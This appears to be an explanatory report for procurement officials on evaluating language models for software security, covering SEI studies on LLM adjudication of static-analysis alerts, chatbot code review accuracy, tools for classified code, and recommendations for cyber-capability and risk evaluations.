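All of this advice is for officials who use an LLM while buying something else. An office that buys an LLM has to test the model, and researchers at Virginia Tech argued in 2025 that the tests it can run depend on its access to the model. If the office can use the model only through an online service, it can send prompts and grade the answers, but the supplier may later change the model. If the office has the model's files, it can keep one version fixed and repeat the same tests on it. An office that cannot get the files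 could use the contract to require the supplier to give notice of any change and let the office rerun its acceptance tests before the new version goes into use.

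## Can language models judge flaws in code, and how should their security skills be tested?

Recent language models can judge warnings about code flaws well enough to save analysts a lot of reading, at least on the public test programs the SEI used. They also dismiss some real flaws as false alarms. The number they would dismiss in a weapon's software is uncertain, because a good score on a test suite may not carry over to a large program.

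### Why static analysis overwhelms reviewers

A static-analysis tool examines code without running it and raises an alert wherever it detects a possible flaw. The tool often cannot determine which values a variable will take or which paths through the program are possible. If it raises an alert in every uncertain case, many of its alerts will be false. Somebody then has to adjudicate each alert, which means deciding whether the flaw is real.

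Flynn and Svoboda (2024), in *Static Analysis-Targeted Automated Repair to Secure Code and Reduce Effort*, counted 85,268 alerts in five C and C++ codebases totalling 239,000 lines. The average C or C++ program audited by CERT, the SEI's cybersecurity division, has two million lines and would produce about 700,000 alerts at a similar density. Flynn and Svoboda estimate that one person would need 15.5 years to judge them all, at 117 seconds each. One organisation that works with the SEI considers about 20% of its alerts real. It filters them by type of weakness, then reviews the most critical of those left if it has time.

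Popular open-source software has the same problem. *VulnSAGE* (2026) ran five tools on the 200 C and C++ projects with the most GitHub stars and got 45,440 alerts, even though it counted only five families of vulnerability.

Tools that raise fewer alarms are not a good solution, because they may miss more flaws. In *Accelerating Verification and Software Standards Testing (AVASST) with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Karl, Hindka and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that affected more than half a million web servers. Many static-analysis tools had failed to detect it, and the researchers think this was partly because vendors prioritized speed and fewer false alarms over thoroughness.

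### Asking a chatbot to find the flaws

An analyst could skip the alerts and simply ask an LLM what is wrong with the code. Sherman (2025), in *Value of Using Large Language Models in Building Software for Systems*, reported what happened when SEI staff tried this. They took 1,223 examples of sound and flawed code from CERT's secure coding standards, and experts graded the answers. The share of correct answers was:

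| Model | Flawed C | Flawed C++ | Flawed Java | Sound Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 48% | 63% | 39% | 60% |
| GitHub Copilot | 72% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| ChatGPT 4 | 79% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| ChatGPT 4o | 84% | 84% | 67% | 79% |

ChatGPT 3.5 was also right about only 46% of the sound C examples, so on C code it did about as well as random guessing. The later models did much better, but all the scores are probably too high, because every example and its solution were on the web when the models were trained, and comments in some of the code hinted at the error.

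Some of the mistakes would be hard for a non-specialist to notice. In one example, the code compared two records byte by byte, which can fail because a compiler may leave unused gaps between the fields. ChatGPT 3.5 explained this correctly, but its corrected code compared one field with a function meant for text, although nothing showed that the field held text. In another example, an attacker could insert commands into the program's input. ChatGPT 3.5 warned about a problem that did not exist, ChatGPT 4 found the real one, and Copilot's safety filter blocked an answer three times.

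These tests measure how well the models review code. Sherman relied on other people's evidence about how useful LLMs are for writing it, and that evidence was mixed. Amazon claimed to have saved 4,500 developer-years by using an LLM to upgrade old Java programs, a narrow task where existing tests could check each result. But in one university experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sherman advised organisations to keep their existing security tools and start with easy gains, such as autocompletion and searching documentation. He recommended specialised LLM tools only to organisations with a very well-defined task, skilled staff and a practical way to evaluate the output.

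### How the SEI's method judges an alert

Adjudication is a narrower task than finding flaws, because a static-analysis tool has already picked out a line and named the suspected problem. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, built a tool called LASAA for this. The SEI's approach works as follows:

1. Ordinary static-analysis tools examine the source code and produce alerts.
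2. The LLM-based tool takes in the alerts and the source code.
3. If the model lacks something, such as the definition of a data structure or of a macro (a name that stands for a value or a piece of code), it can ask for it. A driver program finds the definition and supplies it.
4. The model gives its reasoning and a verdict. In the SEI's 2024 design, it calls the alert a real flaw and traces how the flaw occurs, calls it a false alarm and sketches a proof, or marks it uncertain.
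5. The tool runs the model several times on the same alert to catch mistakes.
6. An analyst can check the reasoning, and has to judge the uncertain alerts.

Flynn and Svoboda give a simple example of an alert. A C function receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and stores *a* + *b* in the variable *sum*. The alert warns of a possible integer overflow, meaning the total may be too large for the variable. On most computers the limit is 2,147,483,647, and the C language does not define what a program does when the total exceeds it.

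That line alone does not show whether the flaw is real. Suppose the code that calls the function rejects any number below zero or above MAX_ITEMS. The model requests the definition of MAX_ITEMS, and the driver program returns 1,000. The total cannot exceed 2,000, so the model labels the alert a false alarm and gives that argument as its proof. If *a* instead came straight from a network message, the model could label the flaw real and trace it from a message containing 2,147,483,647 to the line that adds 1.

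The analyst can check a confirmation by following one route through the program. A wrong dismissal is harder to spot, because the analyst has to check that every other part of the program that calls the function limits the numbers.

### What the experiments found

In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts*, Flynn and Klieber (2025) reported the SEI's first tests, with GPT-4 and Llama 3, and considered LLMs promising for the task. The July 2026 study by Klieber and colleagues is a better guide to current practice because it used models that reason at length before answering. Its main results come from OpenAI's o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download the last two, so an agency could run them on its own computers.

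The team used three public collections of test programs. Juliet contains small programs with deliberate flaws, FormAI contains C programs written by an LLM, and SV-COMP comes from a competition for software verification tools. The researchers measured recall and *specificity*, which is the share of false alarms that the tool dismisses. With the error-reduction techniques, the three models reached at least 98% recall and 94.8% specificity on every collection.

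If 20% of the 85,268 alerts mentioned earlier were real, a tool with exactly those scores would leave about 20,000 alerts for people to read and would wrongly dismiss about 340 real flaws. That is a lot of flaws, but a team that had time for only 20,000 alerts and picked them at random without the tool would miss about 13,000.

Klieber and colleagues used two techniques to reduce errors. The *consistency check* runs the model several times and compares the verdicts. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and the tool accepts a verdict only if three runs agree:

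all three right = 0.9³ = 72.9%

all three wrong = 0.1³ = 0.1%

The remaining 27% of alerts would go to a person. In practice, the benefit will be smaller because mistakes are not independent, and a model that misunderstands a macro may do so on every run. The other technique, *LLM reasoning evaluation*, also runs the model several times but then asks it to weigh the reasoning from each run and choose a verdict. The model could then choose a good argument that appeared in only one run, but it may also prefer a persuasive wrong one.

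The results for Juliet and SV-COMP used the consistency check alone, while those for FormAI used both techniques. These figures do not show how much either technique added, because every run behind them used at least one. In calculating recall, a real flaw also counts as caught if the tool sends it for manual attention, so a tool can score well by leaving hard cases to people.

### Had the models seen the test code?

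The models had almost certainly seen some of the test code before. When the researchers removed identifying details from Juliet programs, o4-mini could still often tell which test cases they came from. Another experiment, with flipped verdicts, suggested that the model reasons about Juliet cases rather than just reciting answers. Klieber and colleagues accept that it may still be overfitted to them.

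They therefore rely mainly on FormAI for the claim that their results apply to other code. FormAI's programs are public too, but the researchers scored the models against their own unpublished judgements, which the models could not have memorised. In a few cases the model's explanation persuaded the researchers that their first judgement was wrong, which shows that the explanations are useful. Correcting these judgements may also have inflated the scores slightly, because rechecking disagreements does not find mistakes that the model and the researchers share.

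Running the code gives stronger evidence than an explanation. The team asked the LLM to write a small program that triggers the suspected flaw. For the overflow alert, the program could pass 2,147,483,647 and 1 to the function. The trigger has to be valid, because it proves little if the real software never passes such numbers. The team's validity check rejected every trigger aimed at a false alarm, so a valid trigger is good evidence of a real flaw. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of a false alarm, since the model may have written a poor trigger.

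### Should the model have the final say?

Studies of industrial code disagree about this. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested several techniques at the Chinese technology company Tencent, and the best removed 94–98% of false alarms at low cost. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) argues that LLMs should assist program analysis but leave the final decision to it. In that study, the LLM writes a small program that sets up the conditions around the suspect code, and a conventional analyser then determines whether the error can occur. The researchers tested this method on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs. When the LLM made the final decision instead, it missed real bugs. The method also found a vulnerability that both an LLM filter and human reviewers had overlooked.

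*VulnSAGE* combines an LLM, which interprets the code, with ordinary program analysis, which checks the structural facts behind the LLM's verdict. Under the same procedure for reproducing flaws, 25 of its positive verdicts led to a flaw that occurred when the code ran, compared with three for an earlier LLM tool. This evidence favours letting an LLM confirm flaws in weapons software freely but requiring a separate check before it dismisses a serious alert.

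Some alerts may not need to be judged true or false before the code is repaired. Flynn and Svoboda described a tool that makes small repairs intended to leave the code working as before if the alert was false. They estimated that repairs for eight coding rules would resolve 68% of the 85,268 alerts. The tool covered three rules at the time. It correctly handled all 41 sampled alerts for two of them, but only three of ten for the third, which concerns code that has no effect.

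### Writing tools for classified code

Analysts cannot show classified code to a public LLM, but they can ask the LLM to help write a tool that examines the code. In the approach that Karl and colleagues at the SEI tested, the developer gives the LLM only public material, such as a published security standard or open-source code, and tests the resulting tool outside the classified network. After a security review, staff move the tool inside and run it there, so the classified code never leaves the network and the LLM never receives the tool's findings.

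The team built two tools this way. One is a set of add-ons for the code checker Clang-Tidy that look for violations of particular government requirements. The other, FlowFusion, maps the route safety-critical data takes through a program. It combines *taint analysis*, which tracks data from a chosen source, with a chart of which functions call which.

This protects the code but not necessarily the prompts. If a requirement is secret, an analyst cannot paste it into a public chatbot, and even a series of innocent-looking questions might reveal what a system does. The researchers also did not address whether an internet address could reveal which organisation was asking.

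Five analysts tested FlowFusion by answering nine questions about one program by hand, then the same nine about a similar program with the tool. The median time saved per question was 38.5%, and median accuracy rose by 10%. In total, the analysts saved about 1.3 hours in an experiment that took 6.75 hours. If the 6.75 hours cover both stages, they needed about four hours by hand and 2.7 with the tool, a saving of nearly a third.

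Some of the gain may come from practice, because every analyst used the tool second. The tool also did less well on questions that required combining it with the analysts' usual software. Most importantly, the experiment compared a visual map with manual work, so it measured the value of FlowFusion, not of using an LLM to build it. The researchers only speculate that the LLM made development faster and cheaper.

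The DoD now runs commercial models on classified systems, so fewer analysts need this workaround. Using a finished checker still has an advantage over asking an LLM directly, because the checker applies the same rule every time and a reviewer can read its code.

### Why knowing security facts is not enough

In 2024 three SEI researchers and two from OpenAI published *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks*. One early study had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well on a common exam for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The white paper's authors did not think this showed that it could do the job. As Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity* explains, they wanted evaluators to test LLMs on the kinds of knowledge that a human professional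 needs:

- **Theoretical knowledge** is what a textbook contains, such as how attackers steal passwords.
- **Practical knowledge** is the ability to solve a self-contained problem, such as finding the stolen account in a log file.
- **Applied knowledge** is the ability to reach a broader goal in an open-ended situation, such as removing an intruder from a hospital's network without shutting down its equipment.

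A model could pass the first test by remembering its training data. The hospital task also requires the model to decide what order to work in, deal with unexpected results and weigh one harm against another.

The paper makes 14 recommendations in four groups, which OODA Loop's *Two Emergent and Sophisticated Approaches to LLM Implementation in Cybersecurity* reproduces:

| Group | Recommendations |
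|---|---|
| Define the real task | Write down how people do it; be careful with existing datasets; decide whether the model will work alone or with a person |
| Represent it properly | Do not let a narrow subtask stand for the whole; build the systems the test needs; give the model the aids that people have at work; leave out simplifications found only in exams |
| Make the test robust | Decide in advance how to grade it; vary wording, order and names; watch for test material in the training data |
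| Present the results fairly | Avoid sweeping claims; estimate best and worst performance; test several current models or qualify the claims; say whether the test measures capability or risk |

The SEI's own studies show why this advice is useful. Its coding-standard test used examples whose answers were online. Nobody systematically repeated the trials, so the test could not show how much a model's answers varied. The 2026 adjudication study did better because it checked for memorised test cases and ran the models repeatedly. The paper's warning about subtasks still applies to that study, because judging an alert in a short program is only part of securing a large system.

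### Capability and risk

A capability test measures what a model can do. To estimate risk, an evaluator also needs a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, against what, and what defences they would face. A simple estimate of the extra harm is:

extra harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success

Suppose a skilled gang makes ten attacks a year and the model raises its success rate from 60% to 65%. That adds one successful attack every two years. If 1,000 novices each try once a year and the model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 2%, that adds 19 successful attacks a year. The model would get the same capability test score in both cases. The developer might greatly reduce the risk from novices by restricting access, without changing the model.

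OpenAI had a stake in how people draw this distinction, because it sells models that such tests would assess. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it also approached the SEI about the work. Most of the recommendations make a model harder to oversell, which suggests that OpenAI didn't write them for its own benefit. But a developer could cite the advice against sweeping claims to play down an alarming result.

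### What has changed since 2024

The white paper's advice has held up better than its view of what models could do. In 2024 the paper anticipated that LLMs would support human security staff, not work autonomously, and there were not yet tools for running large numbers of realistic tests in which a model interacts with a live system. By late 2025 models were improving quickly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that the company's models improved their scores from 27% in August to 76% in November. These exercises are mostly self-contained, so they test practical knowledge more than applied knowledge.

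In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Two months later, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.
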